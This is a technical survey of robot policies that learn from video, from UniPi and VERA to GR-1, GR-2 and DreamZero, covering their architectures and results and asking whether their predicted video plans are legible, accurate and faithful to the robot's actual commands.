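# Robot policies that predict video or latent actions, and whether their predictions can be read

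## Learning robot control from video without action labels

A robot policy is a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Policies for general-purpose robot arms learn mostly from demonstrations, in which a person controls the robot as it performs a task while a computer records the camera images and the commands. A growing number of newer policies learn partly from ordinary video, which shows hands and objects moving but includes no recorded commands. One family of these policies predicts future camera frames and converts them into commands. Another compresses the change between two frames into a short learned code, called a latent action, and later maps these codes to the motor commands of a particular robot.

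Policies that predict video or latent actions produce an output between the camera input and the motor commands that a person might be able to read. This output is either a short video of the task about to happen or a symbol from a small list. Engineers could check it before the arm moves, provided that it affects what the arm does.

### Demonstrations with recorded commands

The usual design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs robot commands. According to *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), engineers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, already trained on large amounts of images and text, and training it further on robot recordings. The VLA usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of commands that the robot executes before the next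 prediction. Chunks keep the movement coherent and limit the build-up of small errors.

The recordings come largely from teleoperation. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes how a person uses controls connected to the robot to guide it through a task like folding a shirt. Each training example pairs the images and robot state at one moment with the commands that followed. The network predicts these commands, for instance as joint angles, and training reduces the difference between its predictions and the operator's commands. Researchers call this behavioral cloning. The data suit the robot well because they came from that robot.

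Teleoperated robot demonstrations are expensive to collect. Every hour requires a robot, a trained operator and a prepared scene, and even the low-cost ALOHA teleoperation station costs about $20,000, according to *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026). *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports that teleoperation produced about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, partly because the setup occupied two people, while one person filming their own hands produced about 45 minutes. People also finish each task faster than a teleoperated robot does, so the gap in completed episodes was wider, at 38 for teleoperation and 214 for filming.

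As a result, robot demonstration datasets are small. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* puts the largest openly available one at 3,500 hours. Fifty people spent twelve months collecting the 350 hours in DROID, a widely used dataset. Ma and colleagues estimate the public supply at roughly 20,000 hours on a generous count, though one pooled collection in their table reaches about 35,000 hours with simulated robots included. Private collections can be larger than any single public release. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) puts the data behind popular VLAs in the tens of thousands of hours.

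Pooling data from different robots helps less than one would expect from the total amount of data, because the robots differ in embodiment, or physical form. Two arms with different joints need different commands to lift the same cup along the same path. Open X-Embodiment, the best-known pooled dataset, combines 60 datasets from 22 embodiments but contains only 2,000 to 3,000 hours of data.

### What video has and what it lacks

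Video of people is far more plentiful than recordings of teleoperated robots. Ma and colleagues list one release of 100,405 hours, filmed by 14,228 factory workers with head-mounted cameras, and a web collection of a million hours. The footage is also more varied, because teleoperated arms mostly repeat scripted tasks at a fixed workstation, while people wearing cameras move through kitchens, workshops and shops.

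Another argument for training on video is that it shows how things move. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, point out that a VLA can follow an instruction to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift because it learned her face from web images and the movement from robot data. The same VLA fails to untie a shoelace if no demonstration covered that skill, since captioned still images contain little information about how laces move. Hou and colleagues, however, consider it still an open question whether networks trained on video control robots better than image-and-text networks of the same size.

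Video does not record control commands. *From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that it also usually shows a body other than the robot's, from a different viewpoint. Video gives only indirect evidence of force. For example, a clip of a hand holding an egg does not record how hard the fingers press.

Some projects estimate the missing action labels. Ma and colleagues used software to estimate hand poses in 5,000 hours of first-person human video and convert them into gripper positions. They trained one copy of a network on this video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then gave both the same further training on a target robot. The copy trained on human video did better, most clearly on tasks absent from the further training. Because that copy learned from estimated labels, the result is stronger evidence for using human video than for learning without action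 labels. Ye and colleagues came closer to testing whether robots can learn without labels. They added 12 minutes of human video or 20 minutes of video from another robot, both without commands, and report a relative improvement of over 42% on unseen tasks.

### Inverse and forward dynamics

Suppose a camera photographs a gripper twice, first when the gripper is 10 cm to the left of a cup and then when it is 6 cm to the left. An inverse dynamics model infers an action from the observations before and after it, so from these two pictures it would infer "move 4 cm to the right". A forward dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and an action, so given the first picture and the same action, it should produce the second picture.

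A teleoperated recording contains the picture before, the command and the picture after, so engineers can use it to train either a forward model, which predicts the second picture, or an inverse dynamics model, which infers the command. An inverse dynamics model trained on a modest amount of labeled robot data can then estimate the missing commands in ordinary video, but it can't always get them right. If the gripper already holds a cup and the operator tells it to squeeze harder, the two pictures may be identical, and no model can recover the command from them. The pictures can also differ when the arm did nothing, for example because someone bumped the camera.

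*HWAM* (2026) describes systems in which a single network can act as a policy, a forward model, an inverse model or a plain video generator, depending on the mode it runs in.

### Two routes from video to commands

In the first approach, a video generator takes the current image and the instruction and produces frames of the task being carried out. An inverse dynamics model, or an equivalent component, then infers the commands that would produce those frames. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, call this "imagine-then-execute" and point out that the two parts can learn from different data. The generator can use large amounts of video without commands, and only the inverse dynamics model needs robot recordings. UniPi, from 2023, is an early example. GR-1 and GR-2 instead use one network to predict both future frames and actions.

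Policies in this family are now called world action models (WAMs). A WAM is trained to predict future observations as well as actions, and is usually built on a pretrained video generator. Zhang and colleagues define WAMs by a coupling between prediction and action "during inference" (while the robot is running), but their own list of types includes policies that drop the video branch at that stage. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) also counts policies that predict the future only during training as WAMs. The broader definition, based only on how a policy is trained, fits more of the literature.

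The difference between a VLA and imagine-then-execute is easiest to see in symbols. A direct policy models

$$p(a \mid o, l)$$

where $a$ is an action chunk, $o$ is the current observation (the camera images, often with the robot's joint readings) and $l$ is the instruction. The bar means "given". The expression is the probability of each possible chunk of commands, given what the sensors register now and what the person has asked for. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, write the alternative as

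$$p(a \mid o, l) = \int p(v \mid o, l)\; p(a \mid o, l, v)\, dv$$

where $v$ is a predicted video, the frames over the next few moments. The factor $p(v \mid o, l)$ is the probability of each possible future, and $p(a \mid o, l, v)$ is the probability of the commands once a particular future is fixed. The integral adds up the result over all futures, weighted by how likely each one is. If there were only two, a grasp by the handle with probability 0.7 and a grasp by the rim with probability 0.3, and a certain chunk had probability 0.9 under the former and 0.1 under the latter, its total would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Real systems do not compute the integral. They typically generate a single video and act on it.

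The second formula is an identity, so it holds for any joint distribution over videos and actions, including one in which the video has no bearing on the action. Its last factor is conditioned on the camera image $o$ and the instruction $l$ as well as the video $v$. A network can therefore learn to choose its commands from the image and instruction alone, in which case $p(a \mid o, l, v)$ equals $p(a \mid o, l)$. Ye and colleagues give a stricter version in which the last factor omits the instruction. In a system with two separate parts built to that formula, the instruction could affect the motors only through the predicted frames. A single network that receives all the inputs at once has no such restriction.

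The other route does not use predicted frames to choose motor commands. A latent action model trains an inverse and a forward dynamics model together on unlabeled video. The inverse model takes two frames and outputs a code. The forward model takes the earlier frame and the code, and is trained to reproduce the later frame. Because the code is much too small to hold a whole image, it has to summarise what changed. For the gripper beside the cup, a useful code would represent "4 cm to the right", even though the video has no such label. Many systems restrict the code to entries from a fixed list, called the codebook.

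For each embodiment, engineers still need some action-labeled data to map the codes to motor commands, a step called grounding. *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about LAPA, a well-known method of this type. So neither route removes the need for robot recordings. *SALA* (2026), a recent latent-action system, was trained on the equivalent of 2,678 hours of human video without actions and 888 hours of teleoperation.

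### Legible, accurate and faithful

Before a direct VLA acts, an observer can inspect little besides its commands and a great many internal numbers. Predicted frames seem much easier to inspect because people already know how to watch a video. Some designs pass a visible target to a separate controller, and Zheng and colleagues count the chance to check that target before execution among the main advantages of such designs. A codebook is attractive because someone could presumably label every entry. If a robot's movements reduce to sixteen entries, the labels might be "left", "down" or "close the gripper".

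The predicted frames amount to a video plan of the task. This confidence in them conflates three properties, and a plan can have some without the others. A video plan is *legible* if a person can recognise its content. It is *accurate* if it matches what happens when the robot executes the paired actions. It is *faithful* if the chosen actions depend on it.

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. Its predicted frames are legible, since anyone can follow the gripper as it closes on the handle, lifts the cup and sets it down in the right place. But they are inaccurate, because the robot knocks the cup over when it executes the commands that came with them. They are also unfaithful to how the network chooses its actions. When engineers restore the scene and replace the predicted frames with others in which the arm reaches for a bowl, the network issues the same commands as before, because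 the part that produces actions has learned to rely on the current camera image.

A plan can be faithful but inaccurate. For example, the commands may follow the predicted frames closely, but the cup may slip from the gripper because it is heavier than any in the training data. A plan can also be accurate without being faithful, which is harder to detect. A network that learned frames and commands from the same demonstrations may get both right for every familiar task, even if the network doesn't use the frames to choose the commands. Repeatedly watching the robot do what the video showed would not reveal this. In an unfamiliar situation, the frames and the commands may go wrong in different ways, so a person's approval of the video would not cover the robot's actual movement.

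Researchers have begun to separate these properties, though not always under the same names. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, distinguish futures that only look plausible from futures that agree with the accompanying actions. They sometimes call the latter "faithful", which is accuracy in the sense above. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) sorts policies by the direction of influence: from video to action, from action to video, both ways, or neither. If influence runs only from action to video, the frames predict the effects of commands already chosen, so they cannot have guided the choice. A path from video to action does not establish faithfulness either, because the trained policy may not use it. The direct test is an intervention, in which researchers change an internal value of the running network, such as its representation of the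 future frames, and observe the effect on the output.

Latent codes raise a related problem because their meaning has to be worked out first. Nobody can tell what entry 11 stands for by looking at it. The training objective requires only that the code help to reconstruct the next frame, and a gripper that moves left and a camera that turns right can shift the gripper across the image in much the same way. Zheng and colleagues warn that codes may mix changes an agent caused with changes from other sources. A code may also stand for different things in different settings, so a label that fits an entry in one kitchen, with one arm and one camera position, may be wrong for the same entry elsewhere.

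## Generating a video first and decoding commands from it

Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, treated robot control as a video generation problem. Their system, UniPi, follows the imagine-then-execute design, with a video generator and a small inverse dynamics model. It needs no reward function, the numerical score that reinforcement learning requires for each task, because the text instruction specifies the goal.

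### How UniPi produces a video and acts on it

The generator is a diffusion model. In training, a computer adds random noise to real videos and the network learns to remove it. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up over many steps, with the instruction and the camera image as extra inputs. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of those inputs: at each step the network makes one prediction with them and one without them, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. In symbols, the sampler uses

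$$(1+\omega)\, s(v_k, k \mid o, l) \;-\; \omega\, s(v_k, k)$$

where $s$ is the network's prediction, $v_k$ is the video at noise level $k$, $o$ is the camera image, $l$ is the instruction and $\omega$ sets the strength of the guidance.

The video has to begin with the scene in front of the robot. Du and colleagues first tried to enforce this only at generation time, by fixing the first frame to the camera image while the model filled in the rest, but the later frames drifted away from the scene. They got better results by training the network with the first frame of every video as an input.

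Text-to-video models of the time also tended to change the scene as a clip went on. An inverse dynamics model may then infer that the robot pushed a block that slid by itself. UniPi therefore gives the network a clean copy of the starting camera image with each noisy frame, at every denoising step, as a reference for where everything was.

UniPi generates the frames in two passes. One network produces ten frames, eight time steps apart, covering the whole task. A second network doubles this to twenty frames, four steps apart, which is called temporal super-resolution. In the simulated experiments, each frame measured 48 by 64 pixels and each network had 1.7 billion parameters.

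The inverse dynamics model is a small convolutional network that outputs seven numbers for the simulated arm: six joint values and a contact signal. Du and colleagues trained it separately from the generator, on 20,000 videos with recorded actions. They describe it as predicting the controls from an image, which is easier than inferring a movement from a pair of images. The joint values are target positions, so a clear image of the arm in its next pose contains most of the information the model needs.

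The robot then executes the whole sequence of commands without generating a new video, an approach called open-loop control. In closed-loop control, it would take a new picture after each step and plan again. Du and colleagues chose open-loop control to save computation, since a photorealistic video could take a minute to generate.

### Rearranging blocks in simulation

The main experiment used instructions such as "put a red block right of a cyan block". The simulated arm had to pick up a white block, place it in a bowl that colored it, and put it in the specified position relative to another block. A script produced 200,000 training videos. Du and colleagues trained on 70% of the instructions, tested on the other 30%, and randomized the positions of all objects.

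On simple placing, UniPi succeeded in 59.1% of trials with instructions seen in training and 60.1% with new ones. When the instruction specified a relation between blocks, the rates were 53.2% and 46.1%, respectively. No baseline reached 20% on any of the four measures. The transformer baselines followed a 10-million-parameter design, so their low scores may partly reflect their size. A more informative baseline used a diffusion network similar to UniPi's to generate joint commands without generating video first, and scored between 9.0% and 12.5%.

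Du and colleagues also tested the generator on familiar instructions with parts removed. With no first-frame input, repeated image or super-resolution, it succeeded on 13.2% of placing tasks and 12.4% of relation tasks. Adding only the first-frame input raised these rates to 52.4% and 34.7%. Also repeating the image added less than one percentage point on placing, which was within the margin of error, and almost five on relations. Super-resolution then raised the relation score from 39.4% to 53.2%, presumably because that task is longer and needs more detail between its main stages.

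These 2023 results come from a simulator that made grasping easy by attaching the nearest block to the gripper whenever the contact signal rose above 0.5. The fingers did not have to close around anything, so the experiment could not reveal a weak grip.

Du and colleagues also ran a test with real robot footage. They pretrained the generator on 14 million captioned videos and a large set of images, then trained it further on part of a collection of 7,200 robot clips. They reported 77.1% success, against 72.6% without the pretraining. A generated video counted as a success if a classifier judged from its last frame that the task appeared complete, so these figures measure whether the generator could depict success, not whether a robot could carry out the plans.

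Du and colleagues claim that video plans are "naturally interpretable by humans, making action verification and plan diagnosis easy". UniPi's structure supports part of this claim. Its inverse dynamics model receives images but not the instruction, so the plan is faithful by design. The robot also works open loop, so a person could watch the whole plan before the arm moves. The plan could still be inaccurate. Du and colleagues show example plans beside their executions and say the two roughly align, but they did not test whether viewers could identify the plans that would fail.

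### What later re-implementations found

UniPi's original networks depended on proprietary models, so other groups had to build their own versions. Black, Nakamoto and colleagues built one to compare with their own system, SuSIE, in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023). SuSIE generates a single image of the scene a short time in the future. A separate controller moves the robot toward that image for 20 steps, and then SuSIE generates the next one.

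Black and colleagues tested SuSIE and their copy of UniPi on a real arm, with ten trials per method on each of nine tasks. The tasks were spread across three scenes that ranged from familiar to new. SuSIE averaged 87%, 50% and 88% success in the three scenes and succeeded in 71 of 90 trials overall. The UniPi copy averaged 0%, 5% and 5% and succeeded in three of 90. The researchers attribute the copy's failures to generated videos that contained invented objects and physically inconsistent motion. In simulation, where the images are simpler, the copy completed the first instruction in 56% of trials, against 87% for SuSIE.

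The copy was much weaker than the original. It generated ten frames with no super-resolution stage, and Black and colleagues trained it on batches of four videos for 470,000 steps. Du and colleagues had used batches of 2,048 for two million steps, so each of their networks processed roughly two thousand times as many examples, counting repeats. The real-robot result is therefore better evidence of what a modest video generator could do in 2023 than of the limits of the approach.

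Black and colleagues also noticed that SuSIE's controller still worked fairly well when the generated image contained background objects that did not exist. The controller seemed to respond mainly to the gripper and the target object, so the mistakes that are easiest to spot when inspecting a plan may have the least effect on the robot's actions.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Any-point Trajectory Modeling for Policy Learning*, measured how long it takes to generate video frames. Their alternative, ATM, predicts only how selected points in the image will move. On a V100 graphics processor, their version of UniPi took 8.14 seconds to generate its frames, while ATM took 0.015 seconds, fast enough to predict again at every step. They also tried a smaller video model that predicted a single frame eight steps ahead and then replanned, but it still took 4.51 seconds each time.

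More frequent planning did not help. The re-planning version, run with only one random seed, succeeded in 31% of trials on tasks with varied objects, compared with 60% for the ordinary version, and in 3% on tasks with varied goals, compared with 12%. Wen and colleagues suggest that a frame at a fixed distance in the future is hard to predict consistently. Their ordinary version reached 69% when only the layout of the objects varied, about level with ATM, but only 6% on long tasks, and the robot disappeared from some generated frames. The ordinary version also differed from Du and colleagues' system, since it predicted seven widely spaced frames and used a controller that moved toward each in turn. The LAPA paper later compared its latent actions with UniPi as well.

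### What the frames leave undetermined

A better generator would stop robots from disappearing from the video, but even a perfect video would not determine every command. Grip force is the clearest case, since squeezing a held cup harder may not change the picture. *TouchTwin* (2026) reports that a robot hand policy gripped with 0.31 times the true force when trained on observed finger positions, and 0.99 times after training on simulated replays that incorporated touch measurements.

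Contact is also hard to see. A fingertip one millimetre above a surface can look the same as one resting on it, particularly when the finger blocks the view. In *TouchTwin*, a contact predictor trained on simulations reconstructed from vision missed 32% of the frames in which contact occurred, and touch data reduced this to 13%. *HiTac-WAM* (2026) notes that the timing of contact, the distribution of pressure and the first moments of a slip may leave only weak or delayed traces in a color image. A score based on appearance can then rate a failed grasp as successful. According to *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), similar movements can also produce different patterns of contact, so recovering the exact path of the hand would not be enough to determine the contact.

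Some designs therefore obtain force from another source. The policy in *Video Generators are Robot Policies* (2025) predicts grasping force as a separate output, learned from a sensor on the gripper. If the predicted force exceeds the measured force by more than 300 grams, the gripper closes a little further. *Dreaming the Sound of Contact* (2026) generates audio along with the video, since scraping and pressing make sounds. New policies trained on the system's executions still pressed harder during peeling than the demonstrations did, and the policy that received force as an input pressed hardest. A person who approves the frames in such systems is therefore approving the movement but not the force.

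Joints outside the picture cause a different problem, because an arm with seven joints can usually hold its gripper still while its elbow moves. A frame that cuts off the elbow is therefore compatible with many joint positions. *StableIDM* (2026) addresses this with an inverse dynamics model that fills in the missing parts of the arm from the visible parts and from neighboring frames. It reports coherent movements even when the generated video has cropped arms and small visual errors. However, the filled-in joints come from the model's training data, and someone watching the video never sees them.

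Small errors in visible parts matter too. Suppose each frame is 128 pixels wide and covers 64 cm of table, so one pixel represents half a centimetre. The robot has to pick up a solid block 6 cm wide with a gripper that opens to 8 cm, which leaves 1 cm of clearance on each side. The generator draws the gripper three pixels too far to the left. The inverse dynamics model reads the frame correctly, so it sends the gripper 1.5 cm to the left of the block's centre, and the right finger lands on top of the block.

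A viewer would probably not notice a three-pixel error, which is about 2% of the picture's width. The next frames may still show a successful lift, because the generator was trained on many videos in which a block rises with the gripper. Under open-loop control, the arm would rise and move to the destination without the block. A closed-loop robot would at least plan again from a picture in which the block is still on the table. In UniPi's simulator, the same error would probably have done no harm, because the block would have attached to the gripper.

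Visible errors and bad commands can also occur together. In *EVA* (2026), commands decoded from clean generated videos were smooth, while those decoded from videos with visual artifacts fluctuated, most of all at the gripper and the joint nearest it.

When a task fails, either the video generator or the inverse dynamics model (the decoder) may be responsible. *IRIS* (2026) describes a way to separate the two by running the decoder on real frames from successful demonstrations instead of generated ones. Any remaining failures cannot come from the generator. *IRIS* argues that decoders have received less attention than generators and that their limited ability to generalize is a problem in itself.

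### Decoding through a Jacobian

*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) focuses on the decoder. It introduces VERA, which combines a 14-billion-parameter video generator with a new kind of inverse dynamics model. Its main requirement is that the inferred actions "reliably reproduce the predicted visual transition when executed". The paper calls this property faithfulness, but it corresponds to accuracy as defined earlier.

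An ordinary decoder takes two frames and learns to output the command directly, with no built-in knowledge of how arms move. VERA's decoder first learns the opposite relationship, from commands to movement in the image. Roboticists describe such a relationship with a Jacobian, a table of numbers that gives the effect of a small change in each command on the position of each point on the robot. VERA learns one for every pixel:

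$$\delta p = J(p, o)\, \delta a$$

Here $\delta a$ is a small change in the robot's $n$ commands, $\delta p$ is the resulting movement of pixel $p$ across the image, and $J(p,o)$ is a table with two rows, for horizontal and vertical movement, and $n$ columns, one per command. A network produces these tables from the current image $o$. The table for a pixel on the gripper might show that one unit of the first command moves it 10 pixels to the right. For a pixel on the wall, the entries should be close to zero, since no command moves the wall.

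Training the network requires pairs of frames and the commands the robot executed between them. Standard software estimates how far each pixel moved (optical flow). Training then reduces the error in predicting pixel movement from the command and the error in recovering the command from pixel movement. The data can come from random movements, because the robot does not have to be doing anything useful.

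At run time, the generator supplies two consecutive frames, and the software measures the flow $f(p)$ between them. The decoder finds the command that best explains this flow:

$$\widehat{\delta a} = \arg\min_{\delta a} \sum_p \lVert J(p,o)\,\delta a - f(p) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \delta a \rVert^2$$

The sum measures how badly a candidate command fits the movement of all the pixels. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, discourages large commands and keeps the answer stable when the image contains little information. Suppose a robot has a single command that moves the visible pixels 10 pixels per unit, and the generated frames show them moving 5 pixels. The correct command is 0.5. With $\lambda = 100$, the formula gives 0.495 if 100 pixels on the arm are visible, but 0.25 if only one is. This is one reason why commands are recovered less accurately when little moves in the image. The paper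 lists this lower accuracy as a limitation, along with VERA's inability to reason about force from color images alone.

VERA works in a closed loop. In its standard setting, the generator predicts about 16 camera frames, the robot carries out the actions for the first four, and the generator then predicts again from new images. This limits the build-up of errors such as the three-pixel shift. The robot can also start before a complete video of the task exists, so a person would have to approve a series of short clips instead of one plan.

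The researchers compared three decoders of equal size, trained on the same data. One takes a pair of images and is modeled on UniPi, another takes an image and the optical flow, and the third is the Jacobian decoder. The table gives each decoder's mean squared error in the recovered commands, then its success rate when the robot ran in a closed loop with the same video generator.

| Simulated task | Error, image pair | Error, image and flow | Error, Jacobian | Success, image pair | Success, Jacobian |
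|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a cube in a 16-joint hand | 0.063 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0% | 70% |
| Tasks with a 7-joint arm | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0% | 94% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.071 | 0.059 | 0.046 | 74.4% | 92.5% |

The Jacobian decoder clearly beat the image-pair decoder, and in a separate test with a simulated finger, its advantage grew with the number of joints. With five joints, it needed about half as much data to reach the same accuracy. The paper attributes the gain to the Jacobian structure, but the evidence for this is less complete. On the 7-joint arm, a decoder that used optical flow without a Jacobian had less than half the image-pair decoder's error, so optical flow alone may account for some of the improvement in success. The paper reports no closed-loop success rates for that decoder. The image-pair decoder is also the researchers' own reconstruction of UniPi's,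 and its 0% scores do not show how a version tuned for those robots would do.

The researchers tested VERA on a real arm against DreamZero, the world action model from Ye and colleagues, and π0.5, a VLA. On basic instructions to push or pick up a named object, DreamZero succeeded in 90% of trials, VERA in 60% and π0.5 in 30%. VERA did better than both when the instruction required some reasoning, such as pushing the button that matched the color of a wrench. VERA's failures on the basic tasks came mostly from the decoder, and the generated videos in those trials consistently showed the task being completed. By contrast, when a button was hidden behind a wall, DreamZero's predicted video never showed the robot finding it, so a person watching the video could have predicted the failure.

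## Predicting video and actions in one network

UniPi and VERA generate a video with one network and convert it into commands with another. GR-1, GR-2 and many later world action models predict both the video and the commands in a single network. This avoids errors from a separate decoder, but the commands are no longer guaranteed to come from the predicted images. Whether the images can affect the commands depends on which parts of the network exchange information.

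### GR-1: a future image alongside the command

ByteDance researchers introduced GR-1, a GPT-style transformer, in 2023. A transformer turns each piece of input into a token, which is a list of numbers, and uses an operation called attention to pass information between tokens. A mask specifies which tokens each token can attend to. In GPT-style models, the mask normally lets a token attend to all earlier tokens but no later ones.

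*Unleashing Large-Scale Video Generative Pre-Training for Visual Robot Manipulation* (Wu, Jing and colleagues, 2023) describes a network called GR-1. Its input sequence for each time step contains, in order, the instruction, the robot state (the gripper's pose and whether it is open), the camera images, several image query tokens and an action query token. The query tokens are learned placeholders that contain no information about the scene. The network turns its output at the image queries into a future image, and its output at the action query into a command. It processes ten time steps at once.

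Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns to predict video frames a third of a second ahead, using 800,000 three-second clips from Ego4D, a collection of captioned first-person video. In the second, it learns from robot demonstrations with the combined loss

$$L = L_{\text{arm}} + L_{\text{gripper}} + L_{\text{video}}$$

The first two terms measure the error in the predicted arm movement and gripper command. The third measures the difference between the predicted image and what the cameras recorded three time steps later. The text and image encoders stay frozen in both stages, so training adjusts only 46 million of the model's 195 million parameters.

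GR-1's attention mask keeps the action command from depending on the predicted image. The action query comes directly after the image queries, so an ordinary GPT mask would let it attend to them. During training on robot data, GR-1 instead lets each token attend to all earlier tokens except the image and action queries. The action query can therefore use only the instruction, the robot states and the real camera images. The predicted image is also not fed back as an input at the next step.

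GR-1 thus computes its image and command in parallel from the same inputs. In the notation used earlier, $p(a \mid o, l, v) = p(a \mid o, l)$ by construction. Deleting the image queries from the trained network would not change any command, so the predicted image cannot be faithful, even if it is accurate.

Wu and colleagues suggest that video prediction gives the robot "a strong signpost" for its actions. With this mask, video prediction can help only through training. The image loss and the action losses adjust the same weights, so learning to predict images can produce internal features that also help the model choose commands.

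Experiments on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with 34 tasks at a desk, show how much this helped. The robot receives up to five instructions, each only after completing the previous one. The table gives the average number completed. In the first column, the model trained on all four versions of the desk. In the second, it was tested on a desk that was absent from training. In the third, it trained on about a tenth of the demonstrations.

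| Policy | Familiar desk | New desk | A tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method in each column | 3.06 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| GR-1 with no video prediction | 3.33 | 2.40 | 1.04 |
| GR-1 with image prediction on robot data only | 3.82 | 2.65 | 1.52 |
| Full GR-1 | 4.21 | 3.06 | 2.00 |

Predicting images improved the commands in all three settings, even though the commands could not depend on the predicted images, and pretraining on human video improved them further. At the new desk, the full GR-1 model completed the first instruction in 85.4% of trials, against 53.3% for the best earlier method. GR-1 without video prediction reached 82.3%, so most of that gain must have come from other features of the design. Video helped more over long sequences, raising the share of trials in which the model completed all five instructions from 22.5% to 40.1%.

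On a real arm, GR-1 moved familiar objects successfully in 79% of trials, new objects of familiar kinds in 73%, and new kinds of object in 30%. No baseline exceeded 27%, 13% and 10%, respectively. Contrary to the pattern in simulation, the version that predicted images without pretraining on human video did worse in a real pick-and-place test than the version that predicted no images. Wu and colleagues suggest that its video predictions were less robust without the pretraining.

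### GR-2: more video and longer action sequences

The same team scaled up this approach in *GR-2* (Cheang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), increasing the pretraining data from 0.8 million clips to 38 million, or about 50 billion tokens. The clips came mostly from public collections of human activity, such as cooking and instructional videos, with some robot footage added. The team filtered the footage for visible hands and wrote new captions.

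GR-1 reconstructed pixel values, while GR-2 uses a VQGAN, a network that converts an image into a grid of entries from a fixed list and can convert the grid back. GR-2's transformer predicts the entries for future frames much as a language model predicts words. These entries describe image content, so the list is unrelated to the codebook of a latent action model.

During training on robot data, GR-2 learns to predict the next image and a sequence of actions together. A conditional variational autoencoder, a network that turns a random sample and some context into an output, generates the action sequence. A separate controller then smooths the sequence, accounts for collisions and converts it into joint commands 200 times per second. The arm's actual path can therefore differ slightly from the predicted one.

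GR-2 improved on GR-1 in every reported test. On CALVIN, the average number of instructions completed rose from 4.21 to 4.64 out of five. In a real-world test of moving objects between two baskets, with 122 objects, 67 of them new, average success rose from 33.3% to 79.0%. On 105 real tabletop tasks, GR-2 succeeded in 97.7% of trials in familiar conditions and in about 71% with new backgrounds or in new kitchens, roughly double GR-1's rate. With unfamiliar objects, it succeeded in 55.8%. The two systems differ in their data, image representation and action output, so these gains cannot be credited to the additional video alone.

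Cheang and colleagues describe GR-2's video generation as a planner for its actions. They compared predicted videos with recordings of what the robot did, found a close match, and concluded that the actions try to "replay" the predicted video. The match is evidence of accuracy but not of faithfulness, since GR-1's parallel outputs would also match whenever both were correct. The paper does not specify whether GR-2's action output can attend to the predicted image, and its formula has both as outputs of the same inputs. Zheng and colleagues place GR-1 and GR-2 among policies that leave the link between video and action implicit in the network.

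### DreamZero: denoising video and actions together

Many world action models of 2026 start from a large video diffusion model instead of training a video predictor from scratch. Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA built DreamZero on Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter model that turns a still image into a video. They added small components to encode the robot's state and actions and to decode the actions, and left the rest of the architecture largely unchanged.

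DreamZero works in chunks of 1.6 seconds. For the two-armed AgiBot robot, each chunk contains 48 actions and a short video at five frames per second, stored in compressed form. The network learns through flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. During training, the computer mixes the real video $v_1$ and the real actions $a_1$ with random noise, $v_0$ and $a_0$:

$$v_t = t\,v_1 + (1-t)\,v_0, \qquad a_t = t\,a_1 + (1-t)\,a_0$$

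Both mixtures are pure noise at $t = 0$ and clean at $t = 1$. The network receives them and learns to predict the differences $v_1 - v_0$ and $a_1 - a_0$, which point from noise to clean data. Suppose a clean action value is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and $t$ is 0.25. The mixture is then −0.1, and the correct difference is 1.2. Moving the remaining three quarters of the way along that direction adds 0.9, which recovers the clean value, 0.8.

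When the robot runs, the network starts with noise for both video and actions and moves them toward clean values together. In simplified form, each step is

$$v_{i+1} = v_i + h\,g_v(v_i, a_i, c), \qquad a_{i+1} = a_i + h\,g_a(v_i, a_i, c)$$

where $i$ counts the steps, $h$ is the step size and $c$ stands for the camera history, instruction and robot state. The functions $g_v$ and $g_a$ are two outputs of the same network. The unfinished video can influence the actions at every step, and the unfinished actions can influence the video.

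These equations also mean that the finished video is never an input to the actions in its own chunk. If there are four steps, the network computes the final actions $a_4$ from $v_3$, the video one step before completion, rather than from $v_4$. With many small steps, the second-to-last video would be nearly identical to the finished one, but with few steps the difference can be large.

Ye and colleagues formulate DreamZero as a video predictor followed by an inverse dynamics model, and they describe the video as an implicit visual planner. That formula factors a probability distribution but does not fix the order in which the network computes video and actions. *UniW(A)M* (2026), which describes several such designs in a common framework, notes that the video representations in a joint model can absorb information from the developing actions, even when the formula treats them as a pure video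 generator. If the actions are partly settled early in the computation, they could therefore shape the video that is supposed to guide them.

DreamZero handles past frames more simply. The network caches intermediate results from earlier frames to avoid processing them again. After each chunk, it discards the predicted frames and caches an encoding of what the cameras recorded, so it works in a closed loop, as VERA does. An ordinary video generator would cache its own predictions and build on its mistakes. The cache covers up to 6.6 seconds of video and leaves out past actions to keep errors in them from spreading.

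Ye and colleagues chose this chunk-by-chunk design over a model that generates a fixed-length clip all at once. A fixed-length clip may cover only a few seconds of a 20-second task. Training then either pairs the instruction for the whole task with frames that show only part of it, or drops frames until the whole task fits, which distorts the apparent speed of every movement. In a test on easy pick-and-place tasks, both designs made 50% progress, but the chunk-by-chunk version moved more smoothly and ran three to four times faster.

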